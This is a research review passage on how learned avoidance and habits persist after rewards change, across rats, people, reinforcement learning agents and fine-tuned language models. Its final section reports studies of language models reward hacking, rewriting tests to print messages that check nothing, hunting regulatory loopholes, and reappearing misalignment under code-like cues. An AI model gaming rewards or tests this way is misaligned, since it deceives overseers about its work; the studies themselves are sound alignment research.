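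People can keep traces of an aversion even when they have good reason to know that the danger has gone. In an experiment by Krypotos and colleagues, one shape on a screen always came with a shock and another never did. The researchers then took the electrodes off the participants' hands and asked them to symbolically approach or avoid the shapes. Participants were faster at avoiding the shock shape and approaching the safe one than at doing the reverse. This difference in reaction time doesn't show that anyone would give up something valuable to stay away from the shock shape.

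### When avoiding costs almost nothing

Vervliet and Indekeu also tested whether people stop avoiding a danger once they lose their fear of it. After the button disappeared, participants saw the blue lamp 8 or 12 more times without a shock, and their fear fell. The button then came back for four trials with each lamp. Participants clicked less than they had in training, but they still clicked more often for the blue lamp than for the yellow one. When the button disappeared a second time, their danger ratings rose again.

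Clicking took no effort, so even a small doubt about safety was enough to justify it. The button's return may have created some of that doubt, because the button and the shocks had disappeared together. A participant who clicked and got no shock could also conclude that the click had prevented one.

In the softmax example, an agent that has fully learned that staying is harmless gives staying a value of 0. If jumping carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent still jumps on nearly half of all trials, because the two options are almost equally good. If the penalty is 3, it jumps on about 5% of trials. A precaution with a small penalty can therefore continue after the fear behind it has gone, because the agent gains little by dropping it.

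But avoidance may continue after the danger is gone, even when it means giving up food. Vervliet and Indekeu describe an experiment by Bravo-Rivera and colleagues in which hungry rats could press a lever for food or stand on a platform that protected them from shocks but had no food. The researchers removed the platform and stopped the shocks until the rats no longer froze in fear. When the researchers returned the platform, the rats used it again, although there were still no shocks.

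*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* used a similar platform to test whether past avoidance makes fear harder to extinguish. Some rats could avoid a shock by stepping onto the platform when they heard a tone. Each was paired with a rat that had no platform and received a shock only when its partner did. Both rats in a pair therefore experienced the same tones and shocks, but only one had learned to avoid the shocks.

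Across three experiments, the two groups lost their fear in broadly similar ways. Even when the platform remained available, rats used it much less after one session without shocks. The few differences between the groups were inconsistent, and some favoured the rats that had avoided shocks. In the third experiment, for instance, only those rats froze reliably less on the second day of extinction than on the first.

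A likely reason is that a hungry rat misses food while it stays on the platform. This gives it a motive to step off, and it then hears the tone without getting a shock. The dogs in Solomon's experiment gave up no food by jumping. But the rat experiments had only about a dozen animals per group, so they could have missed a modest effect of past avoidance.

### Avoiding too much

People can also avoid harmless things because they group them with something that was dangerous. In an experiment by Augustson and Dougher that Krypotos and colleagues describe, participants learned to sort eight stimuli into two arbitrary categories. The experimenters then paired one stimulus from the first category with a shock, which participants learned to avoid by pressing a button. Participants also pressed the button for other stimuli in that category, which had never been paired with a shock. Someone with such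 an aversion could learn that the original stimulus had become safe and still have to check several others.

*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) examines how overgeneral avoidance can sustain itself. In the experiment, 101 people played a beekeeper deciding whether to harvest honey from each of a series of hives. The cartoon bees varied in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern, which made 16 varieties. A variety was dangerous only if it combined two particular features, such as six legs and stripes. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one lost 10, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

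A player who gets stung by striped bees with six legs might conclude that all striped bees are dangerous. The player then avoids them all, including those with two legs, and never finds out that half of the striped varieties are friendly. In a round with one hive of each variety, a player who follows this rule earns 16 cents, compared with 24 cents for one who avoids only the dangerous bees.

Some players saw the outcome only when they harvested a hive, while others also saw what each avoided hive would have given them. After 64 trials, everyone took a test without feedback. The players who had seen every outcome chose correctly 81.5% of the time, and the others 71.5%. The others' choices also more closely fitted a rule based on a single feature. In reality, 25% of hives were dangerous. The players who had seen every outcome thought 28% were, on average, and the others thought 36%, though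 this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Only 40% of the players who received information about avoided hives could name the two features that mattered. As a group, the players with this information did not earn reliably more in the test, partly because a few of them harvested from nearly every hive. The experiment shows that full feedback can keep people out of a learning trap. Because these players had the information from the start, it doesn't show whether feedback helps people who are already in one.

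Rich and Gureckis also simulated a learner that received as much feedback as one in the trap, but about randomly chosen hives. It developed no lasting bias, so the trap depends more on which outcomes a learner sees than on how many. They tested further remedies only in simulations, such as making the varieties more distinctive so that learners are less likely to lump them together.

### What forced exposure leaves behind

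Forced exposure lets a learner find out that the danger is gone, which it could not do while it kept avoiding. Vervliet and Indekeu cite early experiments in which rats gave up avoidance sooner if the experimenters had first blocked the response than if the rats had stayed free to respond. But even after blocking, the rats never gave it up immediately, so they probably started avoiding again when they could and then stopped. The early reports give only the number of trials to extinction, so it is impossible to judge how much avoidance returned at first.

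An animal behind glass learns that the signal is safe when it cannot jump, but gets no practice at staying put when it can. The glass may also become part of the setting in which the signal is safe, so removing it could bring the jumping back, much as an extinguished response returns in renewal when the animal leaves the box where extinction took place.

Vervliet and Indekeu's second experiment gives some support to this idea. Instead of removing the button, they told participants not to click it, and this reduced later avoidance more than removing it had. Participants who could see the button while the lamp was harmless may have been less likely to take the button's presence later as a sign that the shocks had returned. But this explanation rests on a difference between two small experiments, and the instruction could have worked in other ways.

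Small precautions can also persist through therapy because nobody notices them. Vervliet and Indekeu give the example of carrying anxiety pills. A person who carries the pills to every party can face the feared situation many times and still believe it would be unbearable without them. To test that belief, the person has to leave the pills at home.

Exposure also works only for people who can tolerate enough of it. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* cites a study of 2,606 patients in prolonged exposure therapy. Three in ten completed fewer than eight sessions, the usual minimum dose, and clinicians attributed 45% of the dropouts to distress or avoidance. Letting patients keep some precautions at first may make them more willing to continue, and some research has found that this does not harm the outcome.

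A patient can sometimes get useful evidence before facing the whole situation. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a woman they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed all the customers were very well dressed and would mock her looks. She stood out of sight near one for an hour and recorded what people wore. Most were dressed casually, and she said this alone gave her the courage to start going in.

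## Reinforcement learning agents tested after a reward change

Artificial agents are easier to examine than rats or people. A researcher can erase an agent's stored experience, read the reward it predicts at any location, or compare it with an identical agent whose rewards did not change. These experiments can show why an agent keeps heading for an old reward, which is often because of how it stores and reuses old data.

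### The Local Change Adaptation test

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which resembles devaluing a rat's food pellets. After an agent learns that a goal has become less valuable, the test measures whether the agent stops heading for that goal from places it hasn't visited since. Wan and colleagues later simplified the test, and their two-goal grid experiment was one version of it.

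The environment has two goals. In the first phase, the agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching the first goal, 2 for reaching the second, and 0 otherwise. It starts each episode in a random place, so it learns about the whole environment. It learns to head for the first goal from almost everywhere. Because it discounts later rewards, the exceptions are places much closer to the second goal.

In the second phase, the reward at the first goal drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode in a small zone around that goal, and a one-way boundary keeps it there until the episode ends. It therefore receives the new reward repeatedly but never revisits the rest of the environment, and it gets no other signal that something has changed. Periodically, the researchers pause its learning, start it at random places throughout the environment, and measure the reward it collects. The first goal's reward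 used to be twice the second's and is now half of it, so the agent should head for the second goal from almost everywhere outside the zone.

As with devaluation, a model-based agent already has all the information it needs to do this, but a model-free agent should fail.

The original test had a third phase, in which the agent could again start anywhere, and scored agents by how much retraining they needed in that phase. Wan and colleagues dropped this score because an agent that can go everywhere can relearn from direct experience, so a quick recovery doesn't show that it used a model. In their version, an agent passes if it earns close to the maximum in both of the first two phases. The third phase is still useful for checking whether a failing agent could learn the new rewards at all.

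### Stale data and forgotten goals

Some of the best agents of the time did poorly in early tests. *The LoCA Regret* reports a 2020 test of MuZero, a model-based program that had excelled at Atari games, in a simple simulation of an underpowered car on a hill. MuZero did much better than a model-free agent but fell well short of ideal model-based behaviour. Wan and colleagues think it fell short partly because it updates its values only along the paths it takes.

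A 2022 study tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of their environment from images. The agents controlled a two-jointed arm whose tip had to reach one of two targets. Both did well in the first phase, but neither redirected the arm in the second phase, after the rewards changed.

One cause was old data in their large replay buffers, which still recorded a reward of 4 at the first target. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports the rewards DreamerV2 predicted at the end of the second phase. With a large buffer, it predicted about 2.5 at the first target, where the true reward was 1, as a model would if half its data on the target were out of date. Since 2.5 is more than the 2 available at the other target, an agent that acts on this prediction should keep going to the first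 one. A plain average of 4s and 1s falls below 2 only when new visits outnumber old ones by more than two to one.

A smaller buffer soon discards the old rewards of 4, but it also discards the agent's experience of other places. With such a buffer, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at the first target but no longer predicted any reward at the second. A neural network uses the same weights for many places, so training it on one place can overwrite what it learned about another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Wan and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer when the rewards changed, which led to the same problem.

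Both agents fail to switch to the second target, but only the one with stale data still overvalues the first. The other agent has correctly revised its estimate of the first target but has forgotten the second, so it no longer predicts a better reward elsewhere. An observer who saw only the arm's movements could easily mistake this for a persistent habit.

An agent that persists in an old habit can still earn more reward than one that fails in another way. In the grid experiment, a model-free agent kept walking to the first goal and collected its reward of 1, while the two model-based agents that failed mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

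Keeping old data in the buffer also slowed ordinary relearning. With that data, PlaNet and DreamerV2 still did badly in the third phase, when they could go anywhere again.

Wan and colleagues found that a modified version of Dyna passed with a learned model. Dyna is an older method in which an agent practises on experience simulated by its model. The modified version used a linear model in which learning about one place affected few others, so training the model on new experience alone erased little of what it had already learned. When they replaced the linear model with a neural network, the agent failed for the same reasons as PlaNet and DreamerV2.

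### Replacing only the nearby data

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy. Once a neighbourhood has reached its quota in their replay buffer, each new experience from it replaces the oldest one from the same neighbourhood, whereas an ordinary full buffer discards its oldest experience regardless of where it came from. So when the agent keeps visiting the first goal, new records of a reward of 1 replace old records of a reward of 4, and the records of the second goal remain.

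The agent needs a way to tell which experiences are close to each other. At the start of training it takes random actions, and a separate network learns to give similar codes to situations that are one action apart. The researchers then freeze this network and use the distance between codes as the measure of closeness.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna passed the test on the hill and in a small grid world presented as images. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed after some adjustment. They learn from sequences of events, so the researchers kept the old sequences and blanked out only the outdated rewards. DreamerV2 now predicted about 1 at the first target and retained its prediction for the second. On the hill, the new buffer held about 30,000 experiences, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

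In the grid world, the agent with the largest ordinary buffers came close to the best possible behaviour for a while in the second phase and then got worse. A test during that period would have recorded a success. At first, the buffer still held enough old data to preserve what the agent had learned about the second goal, and enough new data to correct its estimate of the first. As the second phase went on, the useful old data disappeared as well.

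Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, solved the same problem by giving the agent separate models, each with its own data, for different parts of the environment. When the agent finds an unexpected reward, it works out which part the reward belongs to, clears that part's data and retrains only that part's model. This also let Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer adapt. The agent divides the environment according to the rewards it finds there, which suits a test with two clearly different goals, but it is less clear how it would divide an environment where rewards are spread more evenly.

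Both remedies rest on the assumption that a new experience makes nearby old ones obsolete, which is a good assumption when a reward has changed permanently. If the reward varies from day to day, an agent that keeps only a few recent experiences from each place will tend to overreact to a bad day. The tests by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues were also small. Exploration was easy, only the rewards changed, and the arm needed an average of about 25 actions to reach a target.

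### Later agents

The failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 are now mainly a historical measure of what agents can do, but the reasons for them still apply to any agent that learns from a large store of old data. In October 2026, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* similarly concluded from the LoCA results that an agent that learns a model and plans with it will not necessarily revise the right part of what it knows. The paper also calls the LoCA test narrow.

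Other recent experiments show faster adaptation under easier conditions. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) trained a second network to produce small corrections to an agent's model. The agent then needed only seconds of new data to adapt to changes, including changes in reward. However, the new environment had to come from a known family, and the system had already practised adapting to members of that family.

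In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that collected rewards in a grid for ten episodes, some of them alongside an expert they could copy. The researchers then removed the expert, swapped two of the rewards and ran ten more episodes. All the model-based agents recovered, but they could revisit the whole grid, so the experiment is more like the third phase of the LoCA test than the second.

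One group in that study shows why a control without the reward change is useful. The performance of model-free agents that had simply followed the expert's movements collapsed after the swap, but it collapsed in much the same way when the expert left and the rewards stayed the same. Their main problem was therefore relying on the expert, rather than persisting with the old rewards.

How long an agent takes to adapt may depend on the size of the change. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car needed about 40,000 steps to adjust from simulation to the real world, but only about 10,000 to adjust to a single change in how the real car handled. The paper leaves reward changes to future work. Their size is harder to define, because changing one reward value in one place can change the right behaviour almost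 everywhere, as it does in the LoCA test.

### Reversing the reward, the picture or the controls

The LoCA test restricts what the agent can see. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, September 2026) reports experiments in which agents could explore freely after several kinds of change. The experiments focused on Disco103, an agent update rule discovered by an automated search. Luo compared it with methods designed by people, including the policy gradient methods A2C and PPO.

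Several of the experiments used Catch, a game where the agent moves a paddle left or right to catch a falling ball. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to perfect play. Luo trained agents for 1,500 rounds, changed the game, and then trained the same agents for another 1,500.

In one version, Luo reversed the sign of the reward, so that the agent did best by missing the ball. Both methods recovered almost completely, with Disco finishing at 1.000 and A2C at 0.998. A2C recovered faster, averaging 0.897 over the period after the change, compared with 0.709 for Disco.

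In another version, the ball and the reward stayed the same, but the agent saw a mirror image of the game. Disco finished at 0.992 and A2C at 0.326.

One likely reason A2C copes so well with the reversed reward but so badly with the mirrored picture is that missing is easy. On a grid eight columns wide, a paddle that moves at random misses about seven balls in eight. An agent that has learned to catch every ball can discover the new reward by making one wrong move at the right time. With the mirrored picture, the agent moves the wrong way on most trials and usually needs several random corrections in a row to reach the ball, but a saturated policy seldom makes even one. Luo did not test this explanation.

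The mirrored game should be exactly as hard for a new agent as the original. A2C reached a score of 0.990 on the original in its first 1,500 rounds, but only 0.326 on the mirrored game in the next 1,500, so over those rounds it would have done better to discard what it had learned and start again.

The third kind of change reversed the controls, so that the action for left moved the agent right and vice versa. Luo tried this in a small version of Breakout, in which the player hits bricks with a bouncing ball. This was the only one of these comparisons to include PPO. A2C scored 5.03 before the change and finished at 5.22, while PPO went from 5.12 to 5.32. Disco went from 9.80 to 8.76, so it didn't quite regain its earlier level but still scored far higher than the others.

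Disco still scored highest after the game controls were swapped, but as the better player it had more to lose, and its score suffered most in relative terms. Luo also ran the same agents without the swap, and they kept improving over the same period, with Disco reaching 12.30, A2C 5.69 and PPO 5.84. With the swap, Disco ended at 71% of the score it reached without it, and A2C and PPO at a little over 90%.

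Only the first of these changes altered the reward for a catch or a miss. The mirrored picture and the swapped controls changed which action earned the reward, as swapping the two levers in a rat's box would. A2C therefore did worst when the goal was the same as before. This makes persistence of the old goal an unlikely explanation and suggests that A2C had difficulty replacing a well-practised response.

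Luo's comparison with DQN, which learns action values from a replay buffer, shows how much stale data can distort such rankings. After Luo swapped the controls in Catch, DQN with its usual buffer of 100,000 experiences finished at 0.351, and Disco at 0.965. With a buffer of 28,672, DQN finished at 0.940. When Luo kept the large buffer but emptied it at the moment of the change, DQN finished at 0.934 and recovered much faster than Disco.

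The timing fits the explanation well. The smaller buffer drops the last experience from before the change after 28,672 new ones, and DQN first reached a score of 0.8 after about 31,200 on average. The large buffer would have needed 100,000 new experiences to drop all the old data, but the run ended after 87,000. With the emptied buffer, DQN needed only about 9,600 to reach 0.8.

Emptying the buffer helped less when Luo moved the reward than when Luo swapped the controls. DQN with an emptied buffer finished at 0.788 after the reward moved, compared with about 0.93 without any change, so stale data was not its only problem. By then it was choosing actions at random on only 5% of steps, which may have been too few to find the moved reward.

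Disco carries a memory from one update to the next, separate from the agent's weights, and this memory could make the agent persist in its old behavior. Luo froze it 500 rounds before the reward change in Catch and found little difference in how well the agent recovered.

### Good conduct before or after task-only training

In the experiments described so far, the old behaviour was a mistake once the rewards had changed. But developers sometimes want an agent to keep following a rule it has learned, even if later training rewards it only for getting the job done. Brennan, Lo and Zhao studied this case in *Alignment by Socialization* (November 2026), using a mathematical model and small neural networks.

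The networks faced 144 situations, each with a choice between a task action, which gets the job done, and a conduct action, which respects a rule. The first environment stood in for human judgement. It always rewarded the conduct action in 60 of the situations, and taking the task action in any of these counts as a violation. The second environment, the "sandbox", rewarded the task action every time. The networks spent 20,000 steps in the first environment, or about 139 encounters with each situation, and then 3,000 steps in the sandbox, or about 21 encounters with each.

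How often the agents broke the rules depended mostly on how much of their past experience they kept training on. One kind of network learned to predict which action would be rewarded and chose each action with the predicted probability. It broke the rules more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox encounters per situation if it trained only on its latest experience, but only 12% of the time after all 21 encounters if it kept replaying its whole history.

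A simple count gives nearly the same figure. Suppose a learner starts with one imaginary reward for each action and chooses the task action with probability equal to that action's share of all rewards so far. After 139 rewards for conduct and 21 for the task, that share is 22/162, or about 14%. The rule persists because there is still more evidence for it than against it, as in an agent that averages all its past rewards.

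With full replay, more practice gave proportionally more protection. Brennan and colleagues varied the first stage from about 14 encounters per situation to 139 and then 1,389. The network with full replay violated the rules half the time after 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox encounters, respectively. The network without replay reached that rate after one encounter, however long it had practised.

Occasional violations came much earlier. If someone checked one decision at each encounter, the typical wait for a first violation rose from 6 to 16 to 48 encounters as practice increased a hundredfold. In the mathematical model, the wait grows with the square root of practice, because even a small probability of a violation adds up over many decisions. A system with many copies running at once would produce a first violation sooner.

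Another kind of network learned as a policy gradient agent does, by repeating whatever earned it a reward. Without replay, it took the task action every time after about ten sandbox encounters. With full replay, it kept taking the conduct action almost every time. This also makes sense given its data, since the conduct action had earned the reward in about 87% of all encounters and an agent that maximizes reward should always choose it.

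Brennan and colleagues then reversed the order. The networks first spent 2,000 steps in the sandbox, about 14 encounters per situation, and then 20,000 steps in the environment that rewarded conduct. The predicting network without replay fell below 10% violations within about 30 steps. The one with full replay still violated the rules about 10% of the time at the end, although the later training was ten times as long as the sandbox training. By the counting formula, it would need about 214,000 steps to get down to 1%.

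Replay therefore preserved good conduct in one training order and bad conduct in the other. It trains the agent on its whole history as if the world had never changed, so the agent mistakes any change of reward for a run of exceptions. A developer who knows which stage of training should count could presumably keep the data from that stage and discard the rest, but the agent can't tell which stage that is from the rewards alone.

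These networks had two layers of 32 units each and chose between two actions. The main results are averages over five runs. The 10% figure also depends on the network acting in proportion to its beliefs. A network with the same beliefs that always took the more likely action would have shown no violations, though its beliefs would still have reflected its early training.

### Overtraining on early experience

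An agent may also adapt badly for reasons that have little to do with the old reward. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias in deep reinforcement learning, a tendency to rely so heavily on early experience that later experience has too little effect. In an extreme demonstration, they let an agent collect 100 steps of experience and trained it on them 100,000 times. The agent then resumed normal training but never properly recovered.

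The reward in that experiment stayed the same throughout. The early data was accurate, but there was far too little of it to justify so much training. In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues gave a new network the experience that a badly affected agent had gathered. The new network learned well from it, which showed that the agent had collected useful data but couldn't learn from it.

Their remedy was to reset part or all of the network from time to time while keeping the replay buffer. The remedy for stale data is almost the reverse, with the agent keeping its network and discarding some of its old experience. Choosing the wrong remedy could easily do harm. For example, if the buffer is full of rewards that no longer exist, a reset network will learn them again.

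Of the agents described above, one that trains many times on each experience is the most likely to suffer from primacy bias, because it has the most opportunity to overfit its first few experiences. The networks of Brennan and colleagues that still showed their early sandbox training had a different problem, which was that they weighted early and late experience equally. Their violations were about as frequent as equal weighting would produce, and less frequent than a primacy bias would have made them.

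### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new things. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that standard methods got steadily worse at learning each new task, until they did no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units prevented much of the decline.

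One known cause is that units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, training no longer changes the unit's incoming weights. Luo found an extreme case while trying to train Disco agents on the Atari game Pong. After a million steps, every unit in the first layer of a network output zero for all 18 test images, and none of the 30 runs had improved noticeably. The rewards had never changed, and the agents had no successful habit to give up.

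An agent that has lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things, may keep taking an old action after a reward change even if it doesn't overestimate the old reward. Testing the agent on an unrelated task can help distinguish these two causes. An agent that only overestimates the old reward should learn the new task about as fast as an untrained agent, while one that has lost plasticity should learn it more slowly.

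A2C may have done poorly in the mirrored game because its old response persisted or because it had lost some of its ability to learn. It easily learned to miss the ball after the reward reversal, so it had not lost that ability altogether, but missing may have required very little learning. Resetting only the last layer of A2C's network, which turns its features into a choice of action, could help separate the two explanations. If A2C then learned the mirrored game as quickly as an untrained agent, the old response was probably the main obstacle. If it was still slow, the problem was in the earlier layers.

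## Language models retrained under a different reward

Researchers can copy a language model before retraining it, train the copies differently and then ask each one the same questions, which they can't do with rats. In most of the experiments described here, researchers trained a bad behaviour out of a model by penalising the behaviour or by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In none of them did researchers simply stop rewarding a behaviour and wait to see whether it persisted.

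Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on good answers it would never have produced itself, but reward training can't. Results from supervised fine-tuning may therefore make habits look easier to remove than they would be if only the reward changed.

### Misbehaviour that fades

A model that learns to misbehave in one narrow way sometimes starts to misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

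Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested how easily further training could reverse misalignment learned from bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. To measure misalignment, they asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that were malicious or that promoted something illegal or unethical. In both cases, about 140 correct examples (35 training steps of four examples each) undid most of the broad misalignment. After retraining on secure code, 0.1% of answers still counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. After retraining on correct health advice, the figure was 0.5%.

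The correction was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Health advice stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other topics, but the model corrected with it still wrote insecure code, the original habit, more often than the model corrected with secure code.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of misbehaviour to a "toxic persona", a pattern of activity inside the model that is strongest when it processes the words of morally dubious characters. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, ordinary GPT-4o misbehaved, and when they weakened it in misaligned models, the misbehaviour declined. If insecure code mainly strengthens a character the model had already learned from its training text, a few good examples could be enough to weaken it on every topic. The character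 would still be present in the model, though, and further bad examples might strengthen it again.

The internal pattern can also change before the behaviour does. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona became more active even when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. A score of zero after correction is therefore weak evidence that the model has returned to its original state.

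Correction by reward has been slower and less complete. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps to write either counselling replies or short stories. A reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, scored each attempt. Such training often leads to reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In the counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In the writing task, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

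In a second version of the training, another language model checked a sample of answers every five steps for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Any answer that showed a habit it had found then lost 0.5 from its score. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as before until a penalty covered it. Habits that were rare when first penalised disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones fell to low rates but lasted until the end of training. By then, the model trained with penalties showed fewer than two of the listed habits per counselling reply, compared with more than four for the model trained without penalties.

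One likely reason the common habits lingered is that the reward model still gave higher scores to answers that contained them. A habit that raised an answer's score by more than 0.5 still increased the total reward after the penalty. Policy gradient methods are also slow to remove the last traces of a behaviour, because a model is rarely penalised for something it rarely does.

By the same reasoning, rare habits should fade slowly too, so their quick disappearance needs another explanation. Part of it may be how the researchers decided that a habit had gone. They dropped a penalty after the first step in which none of the 512 sampled answers triggered it. A habit that appears in one answer in 200 would be missing from all 512 about 8% of the time, so they would drop its penalty after about 13 steps on average even if the model had learned nothing.

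In the writing task, a penalty for padding stories took effect at step 25, lapsed, and had to be reintroduced at step 45. The padding may have returned because the reward model still rewarded it and the penalty no longer applied, or it may have continued throughout at a rate too low to notice.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured answers without the listed habits, then used the revised reward model to train a new copy of the counselling model. The new copy developed mostly different bad habits.

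In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model Qwen3-30B-A3B for devising strategies that scored well under simulated regulations in areas such as finance and healthcare. Whenever it found a loophole, they added a rule that closed it, and any later strategy that broke the rule earned nothing. The model then moved on to subtler loopholes. In 32 simulations based on real regulations, it found 61% of the loopholes that authorities had since closed. A copy with fixed weights that was given a growing list of new rules found 43%.

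In this experiment, the use of a particular loophole showed rapid extinction, but loophole-hunting in general persisted. Because loophole-hunting earned rewards throughout, its persistence doesn't show that a habit outlasted its reward.

### Misbehaviour that remains in some settings

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The retrained models could seem well behaved when asked ordinary questions. But when the researchers told them to answer the same questions inside a piece of Python code, which made the request more like the insecure-code training, the misbehaviour reappeared, even in models trained on all 10,000 chat examples.

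In a related experiment, models trained on insecure code and good chat at the same time gave misaligned answers far more often with the coding instruction than without it. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the instruction, and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

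Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. When a user felt bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user felt bored on a road trip.

These results may partly explain why the correction by Wang and colleagues looked so quick, since their 44 questions covered subjects such as health, politics and dangerous hobbies. A model corrected with secure code, the setting where the misbehaviour began, might do better on the harder test than one corrected with chat.

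The same pattern has appeared after training closer to a developer's normal practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of reward hacking in production training, the kind used for released models. A model in that study stayed misaligned in some contexts after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

### How far this resembles renewal

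Training a model on code, correcting it in chat and then testing it with code-like prompts closely matches ABA renewal in rats. In both cases, testing in the setting where the correction took place makes the change look more thorough than it is. The correction also seems to carry over in part, since Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies they studied often reduced misbehaviour even when the prompt contained the cue.

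But rats can also start pressing again in a new box simply because they have left the box where pressing was extinguished. The fine-tuned models misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training, and did well on ordinary questions and on a standard test of truthfulness. This suggests that the models misbehave more because a prompt resembles the original training than because it differs from the corrective training. We can't easily be sure, because the corrective chats covered so many subjects that few prompts would count as a new setting.

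The procedures also differ, because the models were trained to imitate good answers, which is more like rewarding a different response than like extinction. A rat that resumes pressing is repeating the response it learned, whereas the misbehaviour that reappeared in the models, such as malicious advice, was never in the original training examples, which contained only insecure code.

Rats show less renewal when extinction takes place in several settings. If language models are similar, developers should correct a habit across many kinds of prompt, including ones that resemble the prompts that produced it. They can only do this if they know where the habit came from.

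### Good habits under a bad reward

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules and then rewarded it for misbehaving. They taught the rules using documents about them, example answers and finally 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model judged how well gpt-oss-20b followed them. Three of the rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America, which were easy to measure because the original model had neither.

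In one experiment, the researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were written in a particular style. After 60 steps, the model with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, while an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-20b went from 8% to 82%. After 120 steps, the two were about equal. When the researchers also kept rewarding the model with character training for following the rules on some of the other prompts, it still reached 65%.

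The earlier training therefore slowed the change but did not prevent it. Most of the delay must have come from something in the character training other than the rule against harm, because a model that had learned the other rules without that one was slowed about as much.

Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model with character training argued in its written reasoning that its rules didn't apply to the request, compared with 34% for the ordinary copy. Reminding it of the rules did not restore its refusals. It may have kept the rule in some form and learned to make exceptions, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

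In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks where cheating earned a reward. On separate coding problems that no honest solution could pass, the ordinary model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with character training learned to cheat too. But on short written tasks, those models cheated only about half as often as the ordinary model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when bad training came first and good training followed. In both cases, the later training changed behaviour most in the setting where it took place, and more of the earlier training's effect remained elsewhere.

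The two harmless preferences show why such experiments need a control. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived the new rewards, but the one for America often weakened. It also weakened when the later training didn't reward breaking any rule, and even when the researchers continued to reward following the rules. Its decline was therefore probably a side effect of further training in general.

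These results come from one fairly small model, with only one character training run for each set of rules. Restoring the original rewards in a further training stage would show whether the models relearn their good behavior faster than they first learned it.

### Misbehaviour that stops and returns

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to solve programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, though the researchers did not suggest it.

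Both models tried rewriting the tests from the first step, but their own programs usually failed the new tests. After about ten steps, they tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with lines that printed a message and checked nothing. This worked and soon became the dominant method. All five runs of each model went through the same three phases.

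The return of cheating is a poor example of a habit outlasting its reward, although it looks like a relapse. The reward rule never changed, and the early attempts to cheat had mostly failed, so training had not yet built a strong habit that could outlast a change in reward. The closest parallel in animals is resurgence, the return of an old response when a newer one goes unrewarded. The parallel is loose, since the cheating came back in a different form and persisted because it now earned the full reward.

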